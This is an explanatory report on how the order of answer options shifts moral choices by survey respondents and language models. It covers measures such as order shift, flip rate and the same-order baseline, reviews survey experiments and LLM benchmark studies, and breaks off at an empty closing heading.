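# How the order of the options affects moral choices by language models and survey respondents

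## What an option-order effect is and how it is measured

An option-order effect is a change in the answers to a question caused only by the order of the answer options. For example, respondents may choose an option more often when it is listed first than when it is listed last, or the reverse, even though the wording stays the same. Survey researchers have studied the effect in opinion polls for decades, and it also occurs in language models. It is harder to notice in moral dilemmas than in exam questions. When a new order leads someone to a wrong exam answer, an examiner can see the error, but a moral dilemma often has no agreed answer to check the choice against.

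Suppose that a friend is about to give a speech at his sister's wedding and asks what you think of it. You find it dull, and he has no time left to change it. What should you do? A questionnaire could offer the two answers in either of these versions:

| Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|
| A. Tell him that it is dull. | A. Tell him that it is good. |
| B. Tell him that it is good. | B. Tell him that it is dull. |

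### What changes when the options swap places

In version 2 the honest answer moves from first place to last, and its letter changes from A to B. If respondents choose honesty more often in version 1, they may favour whatever comes first (a position effect) or whatever is labelled A (a label effect). Comparing these two versions alone cannot separate the two effects. One way to isolate the position effect is to remove the letters. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. They listed the two parties, for instance a boy and an elderly man, as plain bullet points and presented every scenario in both orders, so that only the position changed.

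In a yes/no question, the answer word can also affect the response. If "Should you tell him that the speech is dull? Answer yes or no" is changed to end with "Answer no or yes", the word "yes" moves but still stands for honesty. To make "yes" stand for the other course of action, the questioner has to ask the opposite question, "Should you tell him that the speech is good?" A respondent may feel a pull towards "yes" or "no" whichever course of action it stands for, and this is an answer-word effect. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the verdict, the answer word and the printed position coincide in an ordinary yes/no answer, so researchers can tell which of them moved the result only by varying them independently. Researchers usually want to know the respondent's stance, which is how strongly the respondent favours one course of action, apart from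 any pull of the answer format.

Option order differs from other kinds of order that can affect moral judgment. Case order is the order in which someone judges whole scenarios, such as the wedding speech before or after a story about a doctor who lies to a patient. Question order is the order of questions in a questionnaire, where a general question about the value of honesty might come just before the speech. The order of facts within a story can also vary, so that the reader learns that the speech is dull before or after learning that there is no time to change it. All of these change what respondents have in mind when they reach the options, while swapping the options does not.

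The effect of option order can depend on where a question comes in the interview. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup Organization telephone polls. They found that the effect favouring the last option grew by about 0.03 percentage points with each earlier question, but they found no such relation among questions with at most 20 others before them. A researcher who swaps the options should therefore keep the question order the same or randomise it.

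### The order shift

A primacy effect makes respondents more likely to choose an option when it comes early, and a recency effect makes them more likely to choose it when it comes late. The order shift measures both effects. It is the percentage of respondents who choose an option when it comes first, minus the percentage who choose it when it comes last, so a positive shift means primacy and a negative shift means recency. Holbrook and colleagues subtract in the opposite direction, so this report reverses the sign of their figures. The average effect in their experiments, 2.19 points towards the last option, is therefore reported here as an order shift of −2.19.

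In a hypothetical split-ballot experiment, two large groups formed at random each read a different version of the wedding question. In the group that reads the honest answer first, 70% choose it, compared with 56% in the group that reads it last. The order shift is 70 − 56 = +14 points. The shift is the same for the other option, which 44% choose when it comes first and 30% when it comes last. The two shifts are equal as long as everyone picks one of the two options. If some people decline to answer, the researcher has to decide whether to include them in the total. Holbrook and colleagues left out those who volunteered a "don't know".

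The balanced estimate is the average of the two percentages, 63%, which gives both orders equal weight. A study that used only one order would have been 7 points above or below it. This option would have had a majority in either order, but an option that gets 54% when first and 40% when last would appear to have a majority only when listed first.

Even the balanced estimate, which averages the results from the two orders, may not match respondents' actual views. Suppose the whole 14-point shift comes from 14% of respondents who pick the first option without weighing it, and everyone else answers on the merits. Then 56% of the sample favour honesty in either order and 30% favour the kind lie. Among those who weighed the options, 56 out of 86, or 65%, favour honesty. The balanced estimate is 2 points lower because it splits the inattentive respondents equally between the two options, which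 pulls the result towards 50%.

Counterbalancing the order means presenting each option equally often in each position. Randomising the order approximates this, more reliably with many answers than with few. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people chose between two courses of action in moral dilemmas, with the order of the options randomised for each item. Each dilemma received five answers, so the two orders could not appear equally often.

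### The flip rate

In the split-ballot example, each person sees only one version, so we can't tell who would have chosen differently in the other. Finding out requires the same person to answer the dilemma in both orders. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the same respondent or model chooses a different option after the swap. Swap consistency is the share on which the choice stays the same, or one minus the flip rate.

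An answer flips when the respondent chooses a different option, whether or not the letter changes. Someone who answers "A" to both versions of the wedding question has recommended honesty once and the kind lie once, so their answer has flipped. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from one question in BBQ, a test for stereotypes about social groups. A model called Laya answered A with a probability of 83% when A stood for "poor people" and 84% when A stood for "rich people". The probability of "poor people" therefore fell from 83% to at most 16%, an order shift of at least 67 percentage points.

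The flip rate and the order shift can differ widely over a whole set of questions. Imagine 100 dilemmas in both orders, and a respondent who always answers a given version in the same way. In each dilemma, call one of the two options X and the other Y. The respondent's answers could fall out like this:

| Answers to the two versions | Dilemmas | X chosen when first | X chosen when last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
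| X both times | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Y both times | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| The first option both times | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The last option both times | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 55 |

The choice depends on the order in 12 + 10 = 22 dilemmas, so the flip rate is 22% and swap consistency 78%. Yet the mean order shift is only 57 − 55 = +2 points, because the dilemmas with a pull towards the first option nearly cancel those with a pull towards the last. With *F* for the share of dilemmas on which the respondent takes the first option both times, and *L* for the share on which he or she takes the last:

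order shift = *F* − *L*

flip rate = *F* + *L*

The flip rate is therefore at least as large as the shift. The same reasoning applies to the split-ballot example. If the two groups are alike and each person would answer a given version consistently, a shift of 14 points means that at least 14% of people would have chosen differently in the other order, though the true share could be much higher.

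Flips that cancel out matter little to a researcher who wants to know what percentage of answers favour honesty, because they hardly change the total. But a shift of +2 points would badly mislead someone who relies on the answer to one particular dilemma, because many more answers may have flipped. The flip rate alone doesn't show whether the flips cancel out. In a set of 100 dilemmas, a rate of 22% could mean that all 22 flips favour the first option, which would distort the total considerably, or that 11 favour the first and 11 the second, which would not change it.

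*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) proves a general form of this relation for any number of options. If every option stands in every position equally often, the unevenness of the answers over the positions equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to the questions that flip. Neither factor requires a list of correct answers, so both can be used for moral questions, although the paper tests them on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Two of the 41 openly released models, each on a different benchmark, had nearly the same overall unevenness, but one had many flips with a mild lean and the other had few flips with a strong lean. In 30% of the comparisons between base models and versions with further training, the overall unevenness and the flip rate moved in opposite directions.

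Option order can change a model's answers to individual questions while barely changing its overall results. In a test of a Korean language model reported in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate at which the model declined to choose by just 0.21 points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the position of the options decided whether it declined or answered.

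Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable, partly because studies test different numbers of orders. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares the original order with one shuffled order. *Maya a1* (2026) rotates up to five options through every position and counts a flip if any rotation changes the answer. This will tend to give a higher figure for the same model, because each extra order is another chance for the answer to change. Refusals can also lower the rate. Jev, another model in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, flipped on about 1% of questions, but it almost always declined to choose between the groups, so it made very few choices that could flip.

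### The same-order baseline

Unlike the respondent in the table, real respondents may not always answer a given version in the same way. A language model usually draws its answer at random from a set of probabilities, so it can choose honesty one time and the kind lie the next. Some answers will then differ between the two orders even if the order has no influence. If a model chooses honesty with a probability of 90% in either order, two independent answers disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the probability is 50%, they disagree half the time. A flip rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, the rate at which answers change when the researcher repeats the question in the same order.

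A real order effect can add surprisingly little to that baseline. Suppose that one model, over many independent answers, chooses honesty 70% of the time when it comes first and 56% when it comes last. Two answers in opposite orders disagree with a probability of 0.70 × 0.44 + 0.30 × 0.56 = 47.6%. Two answers in the same order disagree 42.0% of the time if honesty comes first and 49.3% if it comes last, or 45.6% on average. The swap adds only about 2 points of disagreement, although the order shift is 14 points. For a single question with two options, the addition always equals the square of the shift, here 0.14² = 0.0196. Because a small excess of flips over the baseline is compatible with a sizeable order effect, a researcher who can collect many answers per question should directly compare the percentages choosing an option in each order. Researchers who count flips need to repeat the question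 in both orders, because if they compared the 47.6% with the 49.3% alone, the swap would appear to make the answers more stable.

Ok and colleagues ran such a check on three closed OpenAI models with exam questions, repeating one of the four orders they used:

| Model | Answers that differ on a repeat | Answers that differ after reordering |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
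| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna. Its flip rate over all four orders was 34%, but much of that was ordinary variation rather than an effect of the order. These percentages come from exam questions and may not apply to moral choices, but studies of moral choices need the baseline too.

Some studies avoid the problem by recording the option to which the model gives the highest probability, which in principle stays the same on every repeat. This measure is coarser, because a move from 51% to 49% counts as a flip but a move from 95% to 55% does not. Repeats are harder to arrange with people, because someone who meets the same dilemma twice may remember the earlier answer and stick to it. Huang avoided this with models by sending each question as a separate request, so the model could not see the others.

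Repeated answers in both orders exist for moral questions too. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave frontier models 240 short first-person stories and asked whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. For each story and model, they collected 21 answers with the verdicts in one order and 12 with the order reversed, and found a primacy effect of 2.1 points. All 33 answers agreed in 82.7% of story-model pairs. The other 17.3% is an upper limit on the share of pairs that showed an order effect in those answers, since chance alone could have produced some of the disagreement.

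## Why people favour the first or the last option

Whether people favour the first option or the last depends largely on whether they read the options or hear them. Early options tend to gain on a printed list, and the last option tends to gain when an interviewer reads the list aloud. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) proposes that both patterns arise because people think longer about some options than others, and many stop thinking once they have an acceptable answer.

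### Options on a printed list

Krosnick and Alwin suggest that early options can carry special weight in the final choice because respondents judge later options against them. In a face-to-face interview, the interviewer may hand over a show card, a printed list of the answers that stays in view while the respondent chooses. Someone who reads the card from the top has nothing to compare the first option with, so it becomes the standard for the others. For example, if a list of qualities in a child begins with good manners, the reader may judge honesty by asking whether it matters more than manners.

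The early options also get more thought, because by the end of a long list readers' minds are already full of thoughts about them. This extra thought favours the early options because, as Krosnick and Alwin argue from research on problem-solving, people mainly look for reasons to choose the option in front of them rather than weighing it impartially. In the wedding question, it is equally easy to find a reason to tell your friend that the speech is dull (he asked for your opinion) and a reason to tell him that it is good (he has no time to change it). If you read the honest answer first, you will probably think of the reason for honesty first, and you may never look as hard for a reason to tell the kind lie.

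Krosnick and Alwin's remaining reason is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. Comparing a dozen options takes effort, and a respondent loses nothing by giving a merely acceptable answer. People who read down the card and stop at the first acceptable option will choose early options more often. This should happen most when the list is long and several options seem about equally good, and least among people who find such comparisons easy or enjoy them. Krosnick and Alwin therefore expected a larger primacy effect among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary.

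All of these processes favour the early options on a printed list, so a primacy effect alone is not enough to tell which of them caused it. Cochran (2017), in *The Impact of Working Memory in Survey Methodology*, cites an eye-tracking study by Galesic, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2008), which confirmed that people who fill in a questionnaire themselves focus more on the earlier options. But where people look does not show whether they are finding reasons for the first option or have already settled for it.

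### The 1984 experiment on the qualities of a child

Krosnick and Alwin tested their predictions for printed options with the General Social Survey, a large survey of adults in the United States. In 1984, interviewers showed respondents a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable for a child to have. About two thirds saw the standard order, which began with good manners and ended with being a good student. The others saw the reverse. Krosnick and Alwin excluded the 8.3% of respondents with incomplete answers, which left 905 people in the standard order and 446 in the reversed one.

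For each quality, the table shows the percentage of people who put it among their top three when it was nearer the top of the card and when it was nearer the bottom. It leaves out the three qualities in the middle, which moved by two places at most.

| Quality | Its two places on the card | Chosen at the earlier place | Chosen at the later place | Order shift (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has good manners | 1st and 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% | +16.3 |
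| Is a good student | 1st and 13th | 16.4% | 6.5% | +9.9 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2nd and 12th | 19.1% | 14.6% | +4.5 |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 2nd and 12th | 24.9% | 17.9% | +7.0 |
| Is honest | 3rd and 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% | +17.3 |
| Is considerate of others | 3rd and 11th | 39.5% | 24.9% | +14.6 |
| Is neat and clean | 4th and 10th | 6.6% | 7.4% | −0.8 |
| Is responsible | 4th and 10th | 33.4% | 34.1% | −0.7 |
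| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5th and 9th | 38.6% | 40.8% | −2.2 |
| Obeys his parents well | 5th and 9th | 36.8% | 30.7% | +6.1 |

Six qualities were among the first three in one of the two orders, and respondents chose all six more often in that order, by 11.6 points on average. They chose the qualities that moved between fourth and tenth place about equally often in both orders. Since respondents had to name three qualities, some may have taken the first three that seemed good enough, although the experiment cannot show that they did. These shifts come from choosing three options out of 13, so they are not directly comparable with shifts in two-option questions.

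Honesty was the most popular quality in both orders, but a majority chose it only when it appeared near the top of the list. Good manners ranked fifth in the standard order and eleventh in the reversed one, while consideration for others rose from sixth to third.

When the interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, the order made almost no difference. The exception was good manners, which 25.8% of respondents put among the least important when it came last and 20.7% when it came first. Krosnick and Alwin point out that by then the respondents knew the list and had three fewer qualities to consider. Both facts make the choice easier, so the weaker effect fits their theory.

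They also compared two groups of respondents. One had no education beyond high school and got at most 6 of 10 words right in a vocabulary test. The other had attended college and got at least 7 right. The order effect was statistically significant for all six qualities from the ends of the card in the less educated group, but for only one in the more educated group. Unequal group sizes explain part of this difference, but the effect was also substantially larger among the less educated for four of the six qualities.

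The assignment to the two orders was not purely random, because the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. Their argument is convincing for good manners. Less educated respondents tended to value manners more, and there were more of them in the group that saw manners last, which would have raised the lower of the two percentages. But they also tended to value obedience more, and there were more of them in the group that saw it earlier, so the imbalance may have exaggerated the effect for obedience. It is unlikely to explain the large effect for honesty, which was almost unrelated to the pattern of values on which the educational groups differed.

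That pattern is a single dimension that earlier researchers had found in answers to this question. People at one end prefer obedience, good manners and cleanliness, and people at the other prefer sound judgment, curiosity and responsibility. Krosnick and Alwin found the same dimension in both orders, and each quality reflected it to the same degree in both. Placing a quality early made the answers about it vary more, but the extra variation was unrelated to the underlying values. A researcher could therefore have used either card to study which values go together, but not to measure what percentage of people value honesty.

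The order may have altered how strongly these values were related to income. People with higher incomes leaned towards judgment and curiosity in both groups, but the correlation was −0.27 in the standard order and −0.46 in the reversed one. Krosnick and Alwin treat this as evidence that relations between variables can depend on the order. The evidence is weak because the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and became less clear once they controlled for education and occupation.

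### Options read aloud

When an interviewer reads the options aloud, respondents cannot choose how long to think about each one before they hear the next. The interviewer stops and waits only after the last option, so respondents can think about it longest without interruption. If people mainly look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering, they will find more reasons for the last option, which produces a recency effect.

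Memory may add to this when the list is long and respondents have no card to look at. The first items of a list are the most likely to enter long-term memory, and the last ones are still in short-term memory when the respondent has to answer. Krosnick and Alwin therefore expected people to remember both ends of a long spoken list better than the middle, and perhaps to choose those options more often. They did not expect memory to matter for short lists that are easy to remember.

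The 1984 experiment used only printed cards, so it could not test the predictions for spoken options. An experiment that Schwarz (2006) describes in *Measurement* used the same question in both forms. It asked younger and older adults which of four cities they found most attractive, with Washington, DC, either first or last:

| Presentation | Age | Chosen when first | Chosen when last | Order shift (points) |
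|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read aloud | 20 to 40 | 29% | 37% | −8 |
| Read aloud | 65 and over | 17% | 41% | −24 |
| In writing | 20 to 40 | 36% | 28% | +8 |
| In writing | 65 and over | 22% | 13% | +9 |

The direction of the effect changed with the form of presentation in both age groups, as Krosnick and Alwin's theory predicts. This is more convincing evidence than a comparison between a printed survey and a telephone survey on different topics, where the questions could explain the difference. Schwarz and colleagues (1990), in *The Impact of Administration Mode*, concluded that whether option-order effects appear depends on how researchers administer a survey, while the effects of question wording are relatively independent of it.

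Telephone surveys provide most of the evidence on spoken options. McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and recency response-order effects in interview surveys*, found extensive recency effects in questions about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia, a feeling of being cut off from society. The largest collection is the set of two-option Gallup experiments that Holbrook and colleagues analysed, with the average order shift of −2.19 points mentioned earlier. The individual results were distributed as follows:

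| Result of the experiment | Share of the 548 experiments |
|---|---:|
| Statistically significant recency | 19.2% |
| Recency, not significant | 42.7% |
| No difference | 1.1% |
| Primacy, not significant | 35.2% |
| Statistically significant primacy | 1.8% |

Chance alone could explain the number of significant primacy effects, but not the number of significant recency effects. The order may also have made a difference in the other 79% of the experiments. They had 853 respondents on average, and when that many people are split into two groups, chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by 3 or 4 points, so a single experiment would usually miss a shift of 2 points. The average effect of order may not hold for moral questions, because most of the questions were about politics. More than a quarter concerned elections or candidates, another 18% concerned the scandals around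 President Bill Clinton, and only six of the 548 were about the death penalty.

### Difficult questions and the point at which people start to answer

If recency effects come from people saving effort, they should be larger for questions that demand more effort. Holbrook and colleagues combined each question's number of sentences, sentence length and word length into an index of difficulty from 0 to 1. Other things being equal, a question at the top of this index would have a recency effect about 18 points larger than one at the bottom. Real questions differ by much less, because a question reaches the top only if it has the highest value on all three measures.

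Recency was 1.9 points stronger when each option was a complete sentence than when each was a single word, but short phrases made no clear difference. It was also slightly stronger when the options did not exclude each other, although this result was only marginally significant. Options such as "trustworthy" and "dangerous" give the respondent two ideas to understand, rather than the single idea in "friendly" and "not friendly".

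Difficulty had a much stronger effect on less educated respondents. The estimated difference between the easiest and the hardest possible question was 28 points among people who had not finished high school, 21 points among those who had, and 1 point, which could be chance, among people who had attended college. Satisficing theory predicts this pattern, since hard questions should cause the most trouble for the people who find them hardest.

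Holbrook and colleagues also suspected that the structure of a question influences when respondents begin to look for an answer. Applied to the wedding speech, the three structures they compared would look like this:

| Wording | When a respondent may start to answer | Recency effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of the following should you do: tell him that it is dull, or tell him that it is good?" | After hearing both options | Strongest |
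| "Should you tell him that it is dull, or tell him that it is good?" | After the first option, if it sounds like a complete yes/no question | Not clearly different from the strongest |
| "What should you tell him about the speech? That it is dull, or that it is good?" | After the opening sentence, before hearing any option | 1.5 points weaker |

With the last of these wordings, some respondents will have an answer in mind before the interviewer reads the options. They can stop listening once they hear an option that matches it, which can favour the first option and offset the usual tendency to choose the last. Results for this wording and "Which of the following" differed by 4.5 points among people who had not finished high school, but did not clearly differ among people who had attended college.

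Holbrook and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring pauses in recorded telephone interviews. Interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds on average after an opening sentence that sounded complete, and for 0.32 seconds before the "or" in a question that sounded like a yes/no question. The difference was only marginally significant and came from one question of each kind, so it gives the explanation limited support.

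A weaker recency effect also doesn't prove that people answered more carefully. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have taken just as many shortcuts with the open-sounding questions, with some favouring the first option and others the last, so that the two effects largely cancelled out.

### Education, age and memory

The average recency effect in the Gallup experiments was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had, and 0.6 among people who had attended college. Less educated people leaned more towards the early options on a card in the 1984 experiment, but more towards the last option they heard in these telephone experiments. This is some of the best evidence for satisficing. People who preferred certain answers would choose them in either order, and people with a fixed habit of picking the first option would still pick it on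 the telephone.

Children provide further evidence that ability matters. *Children and Adolescents as Respondents* reports that option order had the largest effect on the youngest group, and that the effect shrank with age. With some restrictions, the effect was also larger among pupils with intermediate or poor school results than among those with good ones.

The evidence on old age conflicts. The psychologist Bärbel Knäuper reanalysed earlier survey experiments in 1999, and *The Perils of Interpreting Age Differences in Attitude Reports* (Knäuper, Schwarz and colleagues, 2007) summarises the result. Across 14 experiments, the recency effect averaged 31 points among respondents aged 65 and over and 14 points among younger ones, a gap of 17 points.

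One of the questions she reanalysed, which Schwarz describes, was from a telephone survey and asked whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult to obtain, or stay as it was. "More difficult" came either second or last. The recency effect was 5 points among people aged 54 and under, which could be chance, and 36.4 points among people aged 70 and over. As a result, attitudes to divorce seemed to become much more conservative with age when "more difficult" came last, but the age groups hardly differed when it came second. An order effect that varies with age can make generations seem to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement.

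Knäuper and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to keep the earlier options in mind while they think about their answer. The experiment on Washington, DC, fits this explanation. The recency effect was three times as large among older people as among younger people when the options were spoken, but the primacy effect was about the same in both groups when the options stayed in view.

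Holbrook and colleagues, however, found no effect of age in the Gallup experiments, where the recency effect averaged 2.2 points among people under 65 and 2.1 points among older people. They suggest that Knäuper's result reflects education. The experiments she used date from the 1970s and 1980, when older Americans had much less education than younger ones, a gap that had narrowed by the time of the Gallup polls. Knäuper did compare age groups within broad levels of education, but Holbrook and colleagues point out that education still varied within those levels.

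The education of older respondents is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two sets of experiments, because even the younger respondents in Knäuper's analysis had an average recency effect of 14 points, more than six times the Gallup figure. The number of options may contribute, since the divorce question had three and the Gallup questions had two. A few questions with very large effects can also greatly raise an average over 14 experiments. The 31-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how much option order affects older people in general. Still, one sign in the Gallup data that age matters is that difficult wording increased recency more among people over 65.

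Both analyses used age as a stand-in for working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Cochran measured working memory directly in 601 people in Nebraska, whom she randomly assigned to a telephone or web survey. They had to remember words while judging whether simple sentences were true, and to recall other words in alphabetical order. They also answered six questions about their tastes, such as whether they preferred fiction or non-fiction, with the options in varying orders. Cochran expected people with better working memory to choose fewer late options on the telephone and fewer early options on the web.

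The results only partly agreed. Better working memory reduced the order effects among people under 65 but increased them among older people, and the pattern differed between the telephone and the web. For questions with two options, Cochran's estimates imply that people past their early fifties with average working memory chose the first option more often on the web than on the telephone, as Krosnick and Alwin's theory predicts. The estimates imply the opposite for younger people with average working memory.

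These findings are tentative. Cochran ran a series of statistical models and warns that the reported significance levels may be unreliable. When she replaced her measures with a simpler memory test from another survey, memory no longer predicted which options people chose. Web respondents also scored much higher than telephone respondents on the working memory tests, and nobody could check whether the web respondents had written the words down.

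### How plausibility can reverse the effect

The account so far assumes that thinking about an option makes people more likely to choose it. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, question this assumption. They treat each option as a short persuasive argument. If it seems plausible, further thought produces reasons to agree, and the option gains from a position where it gets more attention. If it seems implausible, further thought exposes its flaws, and the same position harms it. Their model leads to four predictions:

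| Presentation | An option that the respondent finds plausible | An option that the respondent finds implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Printed | Gains from coming early | Gains from coming late |
| Read aloud | Gains from coming late | Gains from coming early |

Suppose someone who disapproves of lying reads the wedding question. If "tell him that it is good" comes first, she gives it the most thought and finds several objections to it. If it comes last, she has fewer objections in mind when she chooses, so she is a little more likely to accept the lie. But with only two options, moving the lie to the end also moves the honest answer to the front, where she finds more reasons in its favour. These effects work against each other, and the model does not predict which is stronger. Its predictions are clearer when the respondent feels the same way about both options. A printed question should produce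 primacy if both seem plausible, and recency if both seem objectionable, as they may in a moral dilemma where every choice harms someone.

People also differ in what they find plausible. A liberal proposal near the top of a printed list should gain support among liberals and lose it among conservatives. These effects can cancel out in a sample that contains both groups. A researcher could detect the effects by calculating the order shift separately for people with different views.

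Reanalyses of experiments that the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, had conducted in West Germany since the early 1960s supported the model's predicted difference between printed and spoken options. The evidence that plausibility reverses the effect was preliminary, because the reanalyses used respondents' general attitudes to estimate what each would find plausible. Schwarz and Hippler acknowledged that the printed questions were not the same as the spoken ones, and they called for experiments that use the same questions in both forms.

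Researchers are fairly confident that memory is not the main cause of order effects in surveys. People who recall a list immediately after seeing or hearing it remember the end best, so if memory were the main cause, respondents should favour the last options even on printed lists. On long printed lists they usually favour the first options instead, and they can look at the list while answering anyway. Order effects also occur in questions with only two or three options, which most people can easily remember. These objections are weaker against Knäuper's explanation for older respondents, who may struggle to remember even three spoken options, especially if the wording is complicated.

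Order may also matter because an extreme option changes how people see the options that follow it, regardless of how much thought each one gets. Schwarz and Hippler cite a German survey from 1970 that asked which foods on a list were typically German. Respondents chose noodles and potatoes more often when rice came before them, presumably because both seemed more German by comparison. If a researcher moved rice from the top of such a list to the bottom, fewer people would choose potatoes, and this could be mistaken for an effect of the potatoes' own position.

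Schwarz and colleagues found the same kind of contrast when people rated drinks one at a time, so that each drink received about the same attention. People rated the other drinks as more typically German after rating vodka than after rating beer. The contrast also appeared when an earlier question asked what percentage of Germans drink vodka or beer, but not when it asked how many calories the drink contains. So the extreme example changed later judgments only when people had already thought about how German it was.

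## Order effects in human moral judgments

The order of the options can change people's answers to moral questions, but the size of the change varies greatly between experiments. Krosnick and Alwin found that, in the 1984 experiment on the qualities of a child, the share of respondents who chose honesty fell by 17 percentage points when it was listed lower on the card. In other surveys, reversing the answers to a moral question made no clear difference. The best-known experiments on order in moral judgment, including two on professional philosophers, varied the order of the dilemmas rather than the options. Judging one dilemma changed how people judged the next.

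### Survey questions on moral topics

In the 2008 General Social Survey, interviewers asked whether birth control should be available to teenagers aged 14 to 16 if their parents do not approve. They read the answers to one group from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and to another group in reverse. Smith (2009), in *Response Order and Response Balance Effects Experiments*, gives the results:

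| Answer read first | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Strongly agree" (629 people) | 23.1% | 33.9% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| "Strongly disagree" (687 people) | 21.7% | 32.6% | 25.7% | 20.0% |

In total, 57.0% agreed when the agreeing answers came first and 54.3% when they came last, an order shift of +2.7 points. Chance could easily explain this difference. Even if we treat the groups as simple random samples, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to +8 points. The result rules out a shift as large as the one for honesty in 1984, but not a recency effect of 2.19 points, the average in the Gallup polls, or a primacy effect twice that size.

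Smith suggests that people could easily remember such a simple, symmetrical scale and consider all of it. He also cites earlier research in which order effects were smaller and less frequent on rating scales than among separate alternatives. A respondent who hears "strongly agree" can guess the rest of the scale, but can't guess the alternative to "tell him that it is dull". So the birth control result is weak evidence about dilemmas that offer two courses of action.

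The same survey asked Catholics whether the pope is infallible on matters of faith and morals, this time with the answers on a show card. When the card began with "certainly true", 49.9% of 248 people said the doctrine was certainly or probably true, compared with 45.9% of 241 people when it began with "certainly false". This shift of +4.0 points is also compatible with chance. With groups this small, the true figure could be 9 points higher or lower.

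Another experiment in the survey tested the effect of naming both options instead of one, which is easy to confuse with the effect of their order. Interviewers asked some people whether the law should allow doctors to end the life of an incurable patient who requests it, and others whether it "should or should not" allow this. Support was 66.2% with the first wording and 71.3% with the second, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

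The largest shift on a moral topic is the 36.4-point recency effect among people aged 70 and over on the divorce question described earlier. One of that question's three options was to leave the law alone, so it resembles a policy question more than a personal dilemma.

Holbrook and colleagues analysed six experiments on the death penalty, too few to show whether the order of the options affects answers to moral questions differently from answers to political ones. If each experiment had the average sample of 853 people and opinion was evenly divided, the mean of the six shifts would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, larger than the average effect in the whole collection.

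Small order effects are hard to detect on any topic. When opinion is evenly divided, a researcher needs about 10,000 people in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2 percentage points, and about 1,600 in each order for a shift of 5. An experiment with a few hundred participants can therefore miss an effect that would matter in a close vote. Many researchers randomise the order only to keep it from biasing their overall percentages, and they don't learn the size of the shift unless they compare the two orders.

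### The same choice with the sides swapped

Some experiments come closer to measuring a flip rate, because the same person makes the same choice twice. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, usually shown side by side. Each profile lists attributes that the researcher varies at random. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) studied how reliable these choices are in thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents.

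People who saw an identical pair twice, moments apart, chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. Clayton and colleagues model this by assuming that each person prefers one profile but reports the other with some probability, *τ*. Two answers agree if both match the preference or neither does:

(1 − *τ*)² + *τ*² = 0.75

If the error rate *τ* is the same for every choice and the two errors are independent, *τ* is about 0.15. Respondents would then choose the option they don't prefer about one time in seven, regardless of the order of the options.

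One of the surveys asked 134 people to make a clearly moral choice: which of two hypothetical migrants should be allowed to stay in their state. The last of the six choices repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped, and about 19% of people changed their answer. When the researchers then asked how they had reasoned, nobody mentioned having seen the pair before. The survey had no comparison in which the pair was repeated in the same order, so it is unclear how much of the 19% was due to order.

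Three other surveys did include one. The researchers decided at random whether the profiles changed sides when the choice was repeated:

| Survey | Same profile chosen, sides unchanged | Same profile chosen, sides swapped | Extra changes after the swap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 89.0% | 86.5% | 2.5 |
| Two | 86.1% | 83.3% | 2.8 |
| Three | 85.8% | 83.5% | 2.3 |

Most of the answers that changed when the options were swapped would evidently have changed anyway. Clayton and colleagues consider the difference the swap makes too small to matter for their purpose of correcting estimates for random error.

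The 2.5 extra points of disagreement are harder to dismiss when studying order effects, because they are compatible with an average shift of anything from 0 to about 16 points. If people answer independently each time, a 16-point shift in every choice would produce the extra disagreement, which equals the square of the shift (0.16² ≈ 0.025). The same difference could arise if 2.5% of people always chose the profile on their preferred side and the rest ignored the sides. The average shift would then be 2.5 points if all of these people favoured the same side, and zero if half favoured the left and half the right.

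A separate statistical test, on new data for eight published conjoint studies, also suggested that the side on which a profile appears affects the choice. The result was clearly significant for five studies and borderline for a sixth. But the test does not show how large the effect is or which side it favours. The three surveys with the random swap were about housing developments and political candidates, so their figures may not apply to moral dilemmas. Clayton and colleagues found that people answer conjoint questions less reliably than ordinary survey questions, so random error may also be lower in a short dilemma.

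### Judging one case before another

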